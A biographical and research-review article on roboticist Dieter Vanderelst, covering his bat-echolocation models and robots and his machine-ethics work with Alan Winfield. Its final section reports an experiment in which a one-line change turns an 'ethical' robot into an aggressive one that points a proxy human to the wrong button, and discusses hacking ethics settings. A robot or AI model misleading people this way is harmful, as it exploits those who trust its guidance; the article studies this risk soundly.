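# Dieter Vanderelst: from bat echolocation to robot ethics

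## Career and research on bat echolocation

Dieter Vanderelst is an associate professor at the University of Cincinnati who builds robots and computer models of bats. He mainly studies echolocation, or biosonar, which is sensing the surroundings by emitting sounds and listening to their echoes. He also does a smaller amount of work in machine ethics, the attempt to make machines act on ethical rules or judgements of their own. He came to this field as a postdoctoral researcher at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, where he worked with the roboticist Alan Winfield on an ethical robot, one that weighs the consequences of its possible actions against explicit ethical rules. The two later warned that such robots are dangerously easy to corrupt, and Vanderelst went on to work on surveys of the public about which rules robots should follow.

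Vanderelst's bat research came first and accounts for most of his papers. In much of it, he studies how little information an animal needs to do a particular task well.

### Education and posts

Vanderelst studied psychology before working on bats. He took a master's degree in psychology at Ghent University and another in artificial intelligence at Leuven, then a doctorate in biology at the University of Antwerp. His publication list in the University of Cincinnati staff directory (*Dieter Frans S. Vanderelst*) begins with papers on how people recognise written words and acronyms, and it includes a fair amount on malaria and neglected tropical diseases.

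His doctoral thesis is *Clutter rejection in CF and FM bats: from morphology to Shannon entropy* (2012). Bat researchers use "clutter" to mean unwanted echoes from leaves and branches. CF bats call at a nearly constant frequency, while FM bats sweep through a range of frequencies. Shannon entropy is a mathematical measure of information. Antwerp's catalogue gives the year of the thesis but not the defence date or the supervisor. The supervisor was probably Herbert Peremans, an engineer who works on sonar for robots. The catalogue places the thesis in the university's Engineering Management research group, and researchportal.be's *Herbert Peremans* lists him as head of that group from 2003 to 2015 and as co-author of papers with Vanderelst from 2010 onwards.

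Vanderelst held two fellowships during or after the thesis. One, from the Flemish research council FWO, was a continuation in Peremans's Active Perception Lab at Antwerp; the university's project list does not give its dates. The other was a Marie Curie fellowship, funded by the European Union, at the University of Bristol's laboratory for behavioural acoustics and sensory ecology. The Bristol project was almost certainly CHIROCOPTER, a project to carry a sonar device through real bat habitats. The EU's entry for it does not name the fellow, but the University of Antwerp lists Vanderelst as fellow on a project with the same device and much the same description. A republished copy of the EU data, *CHIROCOPTER*, dates the project from 1 May 2013 to 30 April 2015.

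Vanderelst's move into robot ethics is harder to date. Robohub's *Dieter Vanderelst*, a short undated biography from his time at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, mentions his work on ethical robots. He had left the laboratory by April 2018, when a Cincinnati grant naming him began. That June, *A drone made for a dark night* (Miller, 2018) described his bat-inspired robot and his hope that echolocation could be a backup for drones flying in darkness, dust or smoke. He was still an assistant professor in July 2021, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Science Daily* (2021). He now holds a joint appointment in biological sciences, electrical and computer engineering, and mechanical and materials engineering, and the staff directory also lists psychology.

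### What ears and noseleaves do to an echo

A bat has to work out a sound's direction from the single, time-varying signal that each ear receives, whereas light from different directions lands on different parts of the retina. The bat can do this because its head and outer ears strengthen or weaken a sound depending on the sound's frequency and direction. Many bats call through the nose, and the noseleaf, a fleshy structure around the nostrils, shapes the outgoing beam.

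During his doctorate, Vanderelst helped to work out these effects from the anatomy. In *What Noseleaves Do for FM Bats* (2010), Vanderelst, De Mey and colleagues set out to obtain both the emission and hearing patterns of the same species, which they believed nobody had done. The team, which included Inga Geipel, a behavioural ecologist who studies how bats hunt, scanned the heads of preserved bats, turned the scans into surface models and computed how sound would travel around them. Multiplying the two patterns gives the sensitivity of the whole sonar system in every direction.

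Jan Steckel, an Antwerp engineer and another regular collaborator, later cleaned up the scans and recomputed the patterns for a public dataset of seven species. *Full-sphere emission and reception directivities of seven echolocating bat species* (Steckel, 2026) shows that this kind of simulation needs care because the result can depend on where the modeller places the sound source. In one horseshoe bat, sources at the base of a fold between the nostrils produced a beam with several lobes of nearly equal strength, while sources inside the nostril openings produced the single main lobe that Vanderelst's earlier simulation had shown. The data for each species also come from only one specimen.

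Horseshoe bats make long calls that stay close to one frequency, so they cannot learn much about an object's position by comparing how their ears filter different frequencies. But they swing one ear up and the other down while the echo comes in. The difference in loudness between the ears therefore changes during the echo, in a way that depends on how high the reflecting object is and how far it lies to the side. Vanderelst, Jonas Reijniers, Steckel and Peremans simulated these movements in 2011. Their work and earlier robot experiments supported the idea that a bat could locate a single object, such as an insect, using one tone and two moving ears.

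### Avoiding obstacles without a map

The leaves and twigs of a bush return dozens of overlapping echoes, and nobody had shown that the ear-movement cue still works under these conditions. In *Sensorimotor Model of Obstacle Avoidance in Echolocating Bats* (2015), Vanderelst, Peremans and Marc Holderied, a biologist at Bristol who studies bat flight and hearing, therefore asked whether a bat needs to know where the obstacles are at all. They wanted to find the minimal set of cues that would let it avoid them. Biologists had already identified such a set for some tasks. For example, bats seem to recognise water simply as a smooth horizontal reflector, and they will try to drink from any surface that reflects sound in the same way.

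The simulated bat is a horseshoe bat, *Rhinolophus rouxii*, calling at 75 kilohertz ten times a second. After each call the model takes only the first millisecond of sound from the moment the first echo arrives. Sound covers about 34 centimetres in that time, so on a return trip the window corresponds to a slice of space some 17 centimetres deep, starting at the nearest obstacle. The echoes within the slice add up separately at each ear:

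g = 20 · log₁₀ | Σ 10^(gᵢ/20) · e^(jφᵢ) |

Here gᵢ is the loudness of echo i in decibels and φᵢ is a random phase. The random phases model how overlapping echoes of the same frequency sometimes reinforce and sometimes cancel each other.

The bat then turns towards the ear that receives the weaker echoes, which suggest that obstacles on that side are further away or less directly in the path. The model also uses the ears' positions to steer the bat up and down. At each call, one ear points up and the other down, and the bat climbs if the ear with the weaker echoes points up and descends if it points down. The ears swap positions before the next call, so two calls sample four directions.

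How sharply the bat turns depends on the delay of the first echo, which gives the distance to the nearest obstacle. The bat flies at 6 metres per second when that obstacle is 5 metres away or more, and slows in a straight line to 0.3 metres per second at zero distance. Its turning rate R, in degrees per second, follows from its speed V:

R = 665 − 116 × V

with R set to zero where the formula would go negative. An obstacle one metre away brings the speed down to about 1.4 metres per second and the turning rate up to about 500 degrees per second. The model also allows 50 milliseconds for the bat to process the echo, which leaves some 43 milliseconds for turning before the next call, enough for a little over 20 degrees. The bat keeps no picture of the scene from one call to the next.

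Vanderelst and his colleagues flew this model through grids of wires, random clouds of reflecting points, a tilted ring-shaped tunnel and laser scans of two real forest habitats. It collided far less often than a simulated bat that turned left or right at random. When they locked the model's ears level, it still avoided vertical wires but hit horizontal ones about as often as expected by chance. Mogdans, Ostwald and Schnitzler had found the same pattern in 1988 in living horseshoe bats whose ears they had immobilised. In the tilted tunnel, only the versions with moving ears followed the ring.

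The model also predicted that if the bat only needs its ears to point at different heights, fixing one ear up and the other down should work without any ear movement. This held in the simulation, which allowed the idea to be extended to an FM bat, *Phyllostomus discolor*. It avoided obstacles above and below when its simulated ears sat 15 degrees off level in opposite directions.

Old evidence from live bats also fits the idea that they merely compare left with right. Bats without outer ears can still avoid obstacles, and light plugs in both ears impair them little, while a plug in one ear makes them perform worse. These results are harder to explain if the bat first reconstructs the scene in three dimensions, because bats with deformed outer ears locate sounds less accurately. However, the 1908 experiment in which the ears were removed was not done in the dark, so those bats may also have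 used their eyes.

Still, a simulation of this kind can only show that a cue is sufficient. Vanderelst and colleagues accept that real bats probably use more cues when they are available, and they present their mechanism as a robust fallback. The simulation also favors the model bat by letting it climb and dive as freely as it turns. When the researchers limited the angle of climb and descent, the model bat did much worse among horizontal wires. In the forest scans, they left out vertical steering.

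The paper places the mechanism in a tradition that the roboticist Rodney Brooks began, in which a machine runs several separate control loops and each loop takes from the sensors only what its own task requires. No part of the machine holds a general description of the world. (The ethical robot that Vanderelst worked on in Bristol went the other way, since it relied on a model of the world to predict what its actions would lead to.)

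The CHIROCOPTER project examined whether bats could navigate without knowing the layout of individual objects. The team recorded more than two million pairs of calls and echoes outdoors and asked whether a bat could recognise a place directly from its sound, by matching what it hears to stored templates. The project's *Final Report Summary*, published by the EU on CORDIS, tentatively concludes that the templates could support navigation and that, in simulations, a bat could even use them to build a map of a forest.

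Vanderelst, Peremans and others later studied how much information the echoes hold and found them so repetitive that a recording can be compressed by 90 per cent with little loss. "If you can make decisions with little information, everything becomes simpler," Vanderelst said in the University of Cincinnati's *Bats are great at small talk in the air* (2021), explaining that the animal then needs less neural machinery.

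### The robot test

Simulated echoes always simplify real ones, particularly in dense vegetation. In *Avoidance of non-localizable obstacles in echolocating bats* (2019), Bou Mansour, Koreman and colleagues, including Steckel, Peremans and Vanderelst, used real echoes instead. They mounted an ultrasonic emitter and two microphones, set in 3D-printed ears, on a small wheeled robot about as wide as the wingspan of a big brown bat. Because the robot drives on a floor, the experiment tested only left-right steering.

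The main arena measured 3 by 4 metres and held 11 cardboard tubes wrapped in artificial ivy, roughly one per square metre. In an earlier experiment by another group, live bats hunting among obstacles at only a third of that density crashed in 20 per cent of trials. The team also lined a corridor 3 metres long and 90 centimetres wide with egg cartons so that every call would return as many overlapping echoes.

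The team compared two ways of steering. In one, the sonar head always pointed straight ahead, as in the 2015 simulation. In the other, the head turned first and the body followed after a short delay, as biologists have observed in hunting bats. The team used a robot turning at random as the baseline and ran ten trials of each method in the arena, with about 600 calls per trial.

| Steering method | Collisions in the arena, against random driving | Corridor runs that reached the end |
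|---|---|---|
| Head fixed forward | 97% fewer | 20 of 20 |
| Head turns first, body follows | more than 80% fewer | 6 of 20 |

With the head fixed, the robot went about 30 seconds of simulated flight between collisions. It crashed mostly in the corners of the arena, because the algorithm treated two converging walls as a corridor and drove the robot between them into the corner.

The moving head's poor performance is a useful result. Scanning helps if the bat can tell where things are, but it also means the bat is no longer listening in the direction it is flying. This fits other researchers' finding that bats flying down a corridor of hanging chains stop scanning and keep their heads forward.

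The Cincinnati robot can be compared with the Robat, a wheeled robot from Tel Aviv University that Itamar Eliakim and colleagues had described the year before. The Robat estimates the direction of objects from the difference in arrival time at its two ears, and it maps its surroundings as it drives. Bou Mansour and colleagues object that bats may not be able to use this time difference to locate individual objects, and that their own ivy-covered tubes would probably make such estimates less accurate. But the two teams ran their robots on different courses and gave them different tasks. Echoes can give a machine enough information to build a map, as the Robat shows, but the Cincinnati robot avoided obstacles without one. Bats might well build maps and still avoid obstacles without using them.

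The premise that bats receive too many overlapping echoes to analyse one by one also has support outside Vanderelst's group. Athia Haron told MRCVSonline that the task becomes too difficult for the animals. At Bristol, where Holderied is now professor of sensory biology, Haron and colleagues built what they call a Bat Accelerator Machine to test whether bats steer by the flow of echoes past them.

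### Finding an insect on a leaf

The common big-eared bat, *Micronycteris microtis*, picks silent, motionless insects off leaves in the dark. Biologists long thought this was impossible with echolocation alone, because the echo from the leaf ought to drown out the echo from the insect.

*Bats Actively Use Leaves as Specular Reflectors to Detect Acoustically Camouflaged Prey* (2019), by Geipel, Steckel and colleagues, including Vanderelst and Peremans, shows how bats find insects sitting on leaves. A smooth leaf reflects sound like a mirror. If a bat calls at it from a slanting angle, nearly all the energy bounces away and an empty leaf returns almost nothing. An insect on the leaf scatters sound in many directions, including back towards the bat, so it stands out. The team measured this with a leaf and a dragonfly and worked out which angles would make the difference largest. Geipel then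 filmed wild-caught bats in a flight cage in Panama with two high-speed cameras and reconstructed their paths. Almost 80 per cent of the approach angles fell within the predicted range, according to the Smithsonian Tropical Research Institute's *Bats use leaves as mirrors to find prey in the dark* (2019).

To choose the right angle, the bat would seem to need to know the position and tilt of each leaf. Nearly all leaves in a forest are empty, so inspecting them one at a time would take too long.

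Vanderelst, Geipel and Peremans proposed in *A robotic model of efficient prey finding in the gleaning bat* (January 2026) that a bat need not measure a leaf to find prey on it. The bat can head for whatever is echoing and give up when the echo gets too weak. As it moves past an empty leaf, its angle to the leaf keeps changing and the echo eventually fades, while the echo from an insect stays audible over a much wider range of angles.

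They tried this with a robot arm on a 3-metre track, carrying two sonar sensors as ears. The arm first moves more or less at random. When it picks up a strong enough echo, it turns its sonar head sideways until the echo is about equally loud in both ears, then moves in that direction. It occasionally tilts the head up or down to make the echo louder. If the echo drops below a threshold, the arm moves randomly again. The sensors work at a wavelength more than twice that of the bat's calls, so they doubled the size of everything else, making the cardboard leaves 40 centimetres tall and the 3D-printed dragonfly 9 centimetres long.

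In the first set-up, five leaves stood along the track, with the dragonfly on one of them. The leaves' tilt varied across trials from 10 degrees forward to 40 degrees back. The second set-up tested whether the result depended on those particular shapes. It used simplified oval leaves that partly overlapped, a cruder dragonfly, and two leaves beyond the arm's reach that served only as distractions.

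The robot homed in on the dragonfly without first working out where the leaves were or how they were tilted. Vanderelst said in the University of Cincinnati's *How do bats tell insects from leaves?* that it "doesn't have to know what a leaf is". The researchers call the strategy a behavioural matched filter. In biology, a matched filter is a sense organ tuned to respond to what matters and ignore the rest, but here the filtering comes from the way the animal moves. Teague O'Mara, a behavioural ecologist at Bat Conservation International who was not involved in the study, said in Smithsonian magazine's *A Robot Is Unraveling the Secrets of How Some Bats Bounce Sound* that the exact angle of the leaves is not so important to the bat.

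These results may not fully carry over to the forest, because the setup had only five leaves, the dragonfly always sat at the centre of its leaf, and the robot waited half a second between pulses. Popular Science's *A robot bat sheds new light on how they hunt in darkness* described the robot as largely confirming Geipel's hypothesis about real bats. The paper claims only that the results make it more plausible that the bats use leaves as mirrors under natural conditions.

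## A robot that predicts the consequences of its actions

Before Vanderelst worked on robot ethics, he studied how animals and machines learn from one another. Copying is a quick way to learn, but it can spread bad habits through a group. The conference paper *Simulated trust* (2008) describes simulated agents that adjust how much they trust others. Each agent relies only on its own rating of the behaviour it sees, so it does not need to know how well the others are doing. The agents learned considerably faster this way in situations where indiscriminate copying did damage. A journal article also called *Simulated Trust* (Vanderelst, Ahn and Barakova, 2009) proposes a similar strategy for animals. *From spreading of behavior to dyadic interaction* (Barakova and Vanderelst, 2011) examines how a robot learns what to imitate.

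Vanderelst returned to that question in Bristol. If an adult switches on a lamp with their forehead, 14-month-old children often copy the movement, but they do so less if the adult's hands were full. In *Rational imitation for robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) explained this difference in terms of effort. Their robot plans its own way of reaching the same result under the same constraints, and copies the demonstration only if the two differ a lot in effort. In their experiment, one humanoid robot copied another's detour when nothing blocked the direct path, but ignored a detour around an obstacle.

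To do this, a robot has to work out what it would do in another's place without moving. Their ethical robot needed a similar ability. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (Winfield and Blackmore, 2021) lists both projects as uses of the same mechanism, which Winfield calls a consequence engine.

### Winfield's 2014 robots and the Bristol project

A consequence engine is a simulator that tries out a robot's possible next actions before it takes one. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) connected one to a small wheeled robot and put the robot in an arena with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A second robot, which could not detect the hole, stood in for a person. Every half second, the engine could simulate about 30 possible actions, each 10 seconds into the future. If the person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot chose an action safe for itself.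 Otherwise, it chose the action least dangerous for the person.

The robot left its route and headed off the proxy human in every run. It did worse when two proxy humans approached the hole at once. Over 33 runs, it saved at least one about 58 per cent of the time and both 9 per cent of the time. In some runs it went back and forth between the two and saved neither. Its successes depended partly on chance, because small differences in starting position and timing sometimes led the engine to detect one proxy human's danger first.

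Winfield wrote in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot* (2014) that the team originally wanted to test a consequence engine but "ended up building a minimally ethical robot". Winfield did not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical in any formal sense.

Vanderelst did not co-write the 2014 paper. His work with Winfield was part of Verifiable Autonomy, a project funded by the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council from 2014 to 2018, according to the University of Liverpool's *Projects*. The universities of Liverpool and Sheffield and the University of the West of England (UWE) ran it together, and Liverpool's project page lists Vanderelst among the researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The imitation paper credits the Bristol grant, EP/L024861/1, under the same project name. The laboratory's role was to build robots that can behave ethically, according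 to UWE Bristol's *Verifiable Autonomy*.

### The argument for simulating outcomes

Robots are making more and more decisions without supervision. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) argue that such robots should be explicitly ethical as well as safe. An explicitly ethical robot can choose and justify actions that prevent harm.

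As far as Vanderelst and Winfield knew, only Winfield's 2014 team and the machine ethicists Michael and Susan Anderson had put moral principles into a physical robot. Others had worked in theory or in simulation. The existing designs used formal logic. Programmers set ethical constraints in advance, and the robot reasoned about whether its behaviour satisfied them. Vanderelst and Winfield point to evidence that human thinking works very differently from this kind of symbol manipulation, and they base their approach on a different theory of the mind.

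The simulation theory of cognition holds that thinking uses the same brain processes as acting and perceiving. When someone imagines opening a door, for example, the brain simulates the action without moving the arm. By association, it then produces the sights and sensations that would normally follow, and these prompt the next imagined action. A person can thus think through a whole course of action without carrying it out. Roboticists call the machine version "functional imagination".

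This ability suits consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its outcomes. A robot that can predict the outcome of each action only needs a way to rank those outcomes. Vanderelst and Winfield consider consequentialism a reasonable place to start because it is implicit in a very common idea of morality.

It is less clear how much the theory shaped the robot. Cognitive scientists have not worked out how the brain computes its simulations, so Vanderelst and Winfield designed their simulator by asking what it would need to do. Their earlier preprint, *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), introduces the same robot without mentioning the theory, though Winfield and Blackmore later named it as an inspiration for the consequence engine. The preprint mainly argues that if the ethics sits in a separate layer, engineers can add it to many kinds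 of robot, check it on its own, and swap in different versions for different users or jobs.

### How the Ethical Layer works

Most robot controllers can be described as having three levels. The top level sets goals, such as delivering a package. The middle level turns them into tasks, such as opening a door, and the bottom level turns the tasks into movements. Vanderelst and Winfield, following the roboticist Ronald Arkin, add a fourth part, the Ethical Layer, which predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores it and can override the robot. In their experiments, an action was a place to walk to, and the layer ran about once a second.

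The robot first infers which of two destinations, A or B, the person is heading for by picking the one closest to the direction of their gaze. It then lists up to five places where it could go itself: A, B and three points along the person's expected path. It drops any point that the person would reach first, and if the person is standing still it considers only A and B. A short list keeps the robot responsive, and Vanderelst and Winfield also cite evidence that people weigh only two or three strategies at a time.

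The internal simulation then plays out each option using models of the robot, the human and the world, which in this case are all very simple. The robot and the human walk to their destinations in straight lines and stop if they come within half a metre of each other. One of the two destinations is dangerous. In the model, the human prefers the robot to follow orders.

For each option, the simulation gives the final distance d, in metres, between the human and the dangerous place. The layer turns this distance into a safety value:

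safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

The value is about 0.08 at the dangerous place, 0.50 at 25 centimetres away and 0.92 at half a metre. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the constants 10 and 0.25 arbitrarily and report that other values give similar results. The layer uses the same formula for the robot's own safety. It also records obedience as 1 if the robot would carry out an order, −1 if it would ignore one and 0 if there is no order.

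Finally, the layer combines these numbers into a desirability value for each option. If the human's safety value is 0.75 or lower, meaning the human would end up within about 36 centimetres of the danger, the desirability value is just the human's safety value. If it is higher, the human counts as safe, and the desirability value depends instead on obedience and the robot's own safety, with obedience weighted more heavily. The robot goes to the place with the highest desirability value if that value exceeds the next highest by at least 0.2. This margin keeps noise from making the robot switch constantly between similar options.

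The scoring is meant to reproduce the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. A robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey humans unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others.

The 2017 version gives obedience a value of its own. In the 2016 version, the layer ignored the robot's own safety once the human gave an order. If the human was in no danger, all the options then scored the same, so the layer did not intervene and the robot followed the order.

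### Four experiments with two robots

Vanderelst and Winfield tested the Ethical Layer on small humanoid NAO robots in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. Two small tables marked positions A and B. A blue robot had the layer, and a red one without it acted as the proxy human. Four overhead cameras tracked both robots by reflective beads on their helmets. The proxy human walked at up to 3 centimetres per second and the ethical robot at up to 8, which gave the ethical robot more chances to intercept it. The proxy human spoke its orders aloud, and the ethical robot used speech recognition to understand them.

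The code was the same in all four experiments. Only the starting goals, the orders and the dangerous place changed.

| Experiment | Danger | Proxy human | Order | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | B | Stood still | None | Set off for B, then went to A |
| Obedience | B | Stood still | Go to B | Went to B |
| Human safety | A | Walked towards A | None | Stopped the proxy human, then went to B |
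| Safety against obedience | A | Walked towards A | Go to B | Stopped the proxy human, then went to B |

(One sentence in the published paper calls B the safe place in the first experiment, but the results show that it was A.)

The robot avoided B when left to itself in the first experiment, so it had not failed to detect the danger when it went there under orders in the second. In the third experiment, the robot put the proxy human's safety above its own. It had to approach the danger to block the proxy human, and it ended up closer to the danger than the proxy human did.

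In the fourth experiment, the robot delayed carrying out its order until it had stopped the proxy human. The preprint adds a control in which A was safe. There, the robot let the proxy human walk on and went straight to the dangerous B as ordered, so it disobeyed only when the human was at risk.

Vanderelst and Winfield show five trials of the first experiment and present the other experiments in much the same way. They plot the robots' paths and do not give success rates.

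### What the robot did not have to handle

The robot followed its rules, but the experiments made prediction easy. The proxy human walked straight to its destination, looked where it was going and stopped half a metre from the other robot, exactly as the ethical robot's model of a human assumed. A real person might look around, change direction or step past the robot.

The experiments also included only one danger, and the robot had its location. That danger existed only in the software. Both robots were programmed to stop half a metre from their goal, where the safety formula gives 0.92, but in the simulation the proxy human walked all the way to the table. The experiments also left out the problem the 2014 robot had failed to solve, two people in danger at the same time.

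*Functional advantages of an adaptive Theory of Mind for robotics* (Bianco and Ognibene, 2019) lists the design as one of seven for robots that interact with people, and describes it as taking mental states into account. In these experiments, the human's mental states consisted only of a destination and a wish to be obeyed.

The robot also met only half of its creators' definition of explicitly ethical, because it could choose an action but could not justify it. In the preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield proposed a module that would explain the robot's choices to ordinary users, but they did not build it. They did produce detailed records of the layer's internal state that researchers could inspect.

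Vanderelst and Winfield accept that modelling humans may be the hardest part, but argue that the model only has to be good enough for the robot's particular job. A shopping assistant, for example, can use a model that predicts when to approach a customer, and a nursing robot can use one that estimates how comfortable a person is while being lifted. This is plausible for narrow jobs, but their experiments did not test it.

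In the preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield also consider a robot that reminds a patient to take medicine. Under a rule from the Andersons, the robot should accept a refusal if both the benefit of the medicine and the harm of skipping it are small. They point out that the rule is easy to express in terms of outcomes, and that a health worker or a database could supply estimates of the benefit and harm. In this example, the layer could apply a practical rule, but the difficult prediction would come from outside the robot.

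Vanderelst and Winfield use Asimov's laws, which others had rejected because they can conflict, only to demonstrate the layer. They do not defend the laws as a guide for real robots, and they treat deciding which ethical rules a robot should follow as a separate and largely unsolved problem.

The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper had made a similarly limited claim about Winfield's earlier robot. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield quotes her as saying that it can attend to "one kind of moral consideration", which is a weaker claim than saying it can choose the right action overall.

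Vanderelst and Winfield describe the 2017 robot as an additional proof of concept that people can program robots to behave ethically, a modest claim that the experiments support. They offer simulation as an addition to logic-based methods because they think the field is too young to rule out any method.

### Making the reasoning checkable

A handful of trials cannot show how a robot will behave in every situation. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey that discusses the NAO robot, notes that testing whether its ethical sense is correct takes expensive and careful experiments. (The survey also describes the layer as telling the robot only what not to do. This is too narrow, since the layer sent the robot to intercept the proxy human.)

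Winfield and the computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher had already taken a first step towards proving properties of such robots in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015). They continued this work with Paul Bremner, without Vanderelst as a co-author. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* keeps the simulation but replaces the single desirability value. They made this change because people find it hard to see why one action scored higher than another, and because arbitrary numbers create an enormous or even infinite set of cases for a program to check.

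Their robot instead keeps separate measures, such as the human's distance from danger, the robot's distance from danger and its distance from its goal. It compares options two at a time, using explicit rules that follow the order of Asimov's laws. If all the options from the robot's normal controller would leave the human too close to danger, a planner suggests points where the robot could intervene. A recorder, which the team calls an ethical black box, logs the process so people can examine it afterwards.

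The team then used a model checker, a program that works through every possible run of another program, to verify that the decision module follows Asimov's laws. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) discusses this robot as an example of checking whether a program implements an ethical theory correctly. For many theories, this means checking that the program ranks the options in the right order. Such a check does not show that the theory itself is good.

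The proof also covers only the robot's decisions based on the information it has. Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world, and aim to show that it acts for the right reasons. If the simulation wrongly predicts where a person will walk, the verified module can follow its rules and still send the robot to the wrong place.

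## Why an ethical robot is easy to corrupt

A proof that a robot follows its rules no longer holds once someone changes those rules. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) found in an experiment that changing one line of code was enough to make an ethical robot behave badly. In a revised version with the same title (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018), they describe the same experiment but draw a conclusion much less favourable to ethical robots.

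### The shell game

In a shell game, a swindler hides a ball under a cup, and the player bets on which cup it is under. Vanderelst and Winfield imagine a player with a robot assistant called Walter, whose X-ray vision reveals the ball. Walter points out the right cup and stops the player from choosing a wrong one. To do this, it needs to know where the ball is, that the player does not want to lose money, and that pointing at a cup will make the player choose it.

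In *The dark side of ethical robots* (Robohub, 2016), Winfield credits Vanderelst with creating the laboratory version. It used two NAO robots in an arena the same size as the one in the earlier experiments. Two spots on the floor, L and R, served as response buttons, which a robot pressed by walking onto them. One button counted as a reward and the other as a penalty. The robot with the Ethical Layer had this information, but the proxy human did not.

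The robot repeatedly used the proxy human's direction of movement to judge which button the proxy was approaching. It then considered five actions: walking to L, walking to R, pointing to L, pointing to R and doing nothing. For each, the internal simulation predicted where both robots would end up. In the simulation, the proxy human always went where the robot pointed, and the actual proxy human was programmed to do the same.

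The layer then gave each robot a score for its final distance from the wrong button, using the earlier safety formula, so a higher score means a better outcome for that robot. If qₕ is the proxy human's score and qₑ is the robot's own, the three versions of the robot differ only in how they calculate the desirability value q:

- ethical robot: q = qₕ
- competitive robot: q = qₑ
- aggressive robot: q = −qₕ

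The layer carries out the action with the highest value, as long as the highest and lowest values differ by more than 0.2.

### One trial with three scoring rules

Suppose that the buttons are 1.5 metres apart, R is the wrong one and the proxy human is walking towards it. The robot stands halfway between the buttons and can reach either of them first. If it walks to R, the proxy human will stop half a metre short, because both robots avoid collisions. With these illustrative distances, the values are:

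| Robot's action | Proxy human's final distance from R | Robot's final distance from R | Ethical | Competitive | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 m | 0.75 m | 0.076 | 0.993 | −0.076 |
| Walk to L | 0 m | 1.5 m | 0.076 | 1.000 | −0.076 |
| Walk to R | 0.5 m | 0 m | 0.924 | 0.076 | −0.924 |
| Point to L | 1.5 m | 0.75 m | 1.000 | 0.993 | −1.000 |
| Point to R | 0 m | 0.75 m | 0.076 | 0.993 | −0.076 |

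The ethical robot points to L, which sends the proxy human to the correct button. The competitive robot walks to L itself. This move scores only slightly higher than standing still, because the score rises with distance from the wrong button and includes no bonus for reaching the correct one.

The aggressive robot has three equally good options, since the proxy human will lose if the robot does nothing, walks to L or points to R. Vanderelst and Winfield do not give a rule for breaking such ties, but in the experiment the robot did nothing.

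The 0.2 margin also works differently here than in the 2017 robot, which acted only if the best option beat the next best by that much. Under the older rule, neither the ethical nor the competitive robot would have acted in this example.

The real robots behaved as expected from the scoring rules. The ethical robot waved its arms to point out the right button when the proxy human headed for the wrong one, and the proxy human changed course. It did not intervene when the proxy human was heading for the right button. The competitive robot went to the right button in both cases, and blocked the proxy human if it was heading there too. The aggressive robot pointed to the wrong button when the proxy human was heading for the right one, and otherwise did nothing.

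Vanderelst and Winfield plot three replications for each version of the robot and each first choice by the proxy human. As in their earlier work, they do not give success rates.

### Helping and harming take the same abilities

Vanderelst and Winfield call their result "hardly surprising". All three robots had the right answer, could predict where the proxy human would go and could change its course. An ethical robot needs these abilities because it cannot help people without estimating what they want and predicting what is about to happen to them. A robot built to exploit people needs them too. The two differ in how they rank the outcomes, and the ranking took up very little of the code.

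Vanderelst and Winfield expect the problem to get worse as ethical robots get better. To harm people effectively, a machine needs to know their weaknesses, preferences, desires and emotions. Ethical robots will eventually need a basic understanding of the same things, so each improvement gives an unscrupulous person more knowledge to misuse. Software agents already compete with people on behalf of whoever programmed them, and Vanderelst and Winfield think competitive robots could do the same in the physical world.

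They also ask whether ethical robots might give people a false sense of security. In their story, an aggressive Walter can make the player lose because the player tends to accept its suggestions. The experiment does not test this trust, because the proxy human had to follow the robot's pointing. A real player might stop listening after losing a few times.

Vanderelst and Winfield think the ease of corrupting ethical robots casts serious doubt on a simple argument for building them. The argument, as presented in their 2018 paper, is that if engineers can build machines that act ethically, it seems unethical not to.

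### Who might change the rules

They worry first that a dishonest manufacturer could build in unethical behaviour, much subtler than that in the experiment, to exploit naive or vulnerable customers or gain a market advantage. They compare this to the Volkswagen diesel emissions scandal of 2015. They see no technical way to prevent it, but they think the damage to a company's reputation would be a significant deterrent. Standards such as BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, might also help. The Volkswagen case is weak evidence against ethical robots, though, because the cars did not have explicit ethics.

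Vanderelst and Winfield worry more about a robot with adjustable ethics settings, because its owner or a support engineer could choose harmful ones, by mistake or on purpose. They therefore recommend hard-coding the rules so that neither can change them.

This advice is hard to apply to care robots because patients want different things. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes a care robot with an ethical layer that weighs a resident's wellbeing against their autonomy. The layer also uses pre-programmed rules, including one that requires the robot to tell a care worker if the resident acknowledges a reminder but does not take their medicine.

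In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), where machine ethicists and commentators each give their own views, Adam Poulsen likewise argues that care robots should adapt to individual patients, but only within fixed limits. Vanderelst and Winfield worry about settings that take a robot outside an "ethical envelope". Fixed limits could prevent this while still letting the robot adapt, which could satisfy both sides.

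Fixed limits would not stop a hacker, and Vanderelst and Winfield consider hacking the most serious risk. Security researchers had already shown that they could hack cars. Vanderelst and Winfield imagine someone changing the ethics settings of an entire fleet of driverless cars and turning them into lethal weapons. They accept that criminals could also hack cars without explicit ethics, but argue that those would be far harder to turn into weapons. An ethical robot's behaviour depends on a few rules, which they think makes it "uniquely vulnerable to cyber-attack".

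They consider two technical defences. Manufacturers could protect the rules with strong encryption, or the robot could check its rules with a secure server before using them. They argue that neither would stop the most determined attackers, who might steal the keys. The same is true of any other software that relies on keys, including the software that controls a car's brakes.

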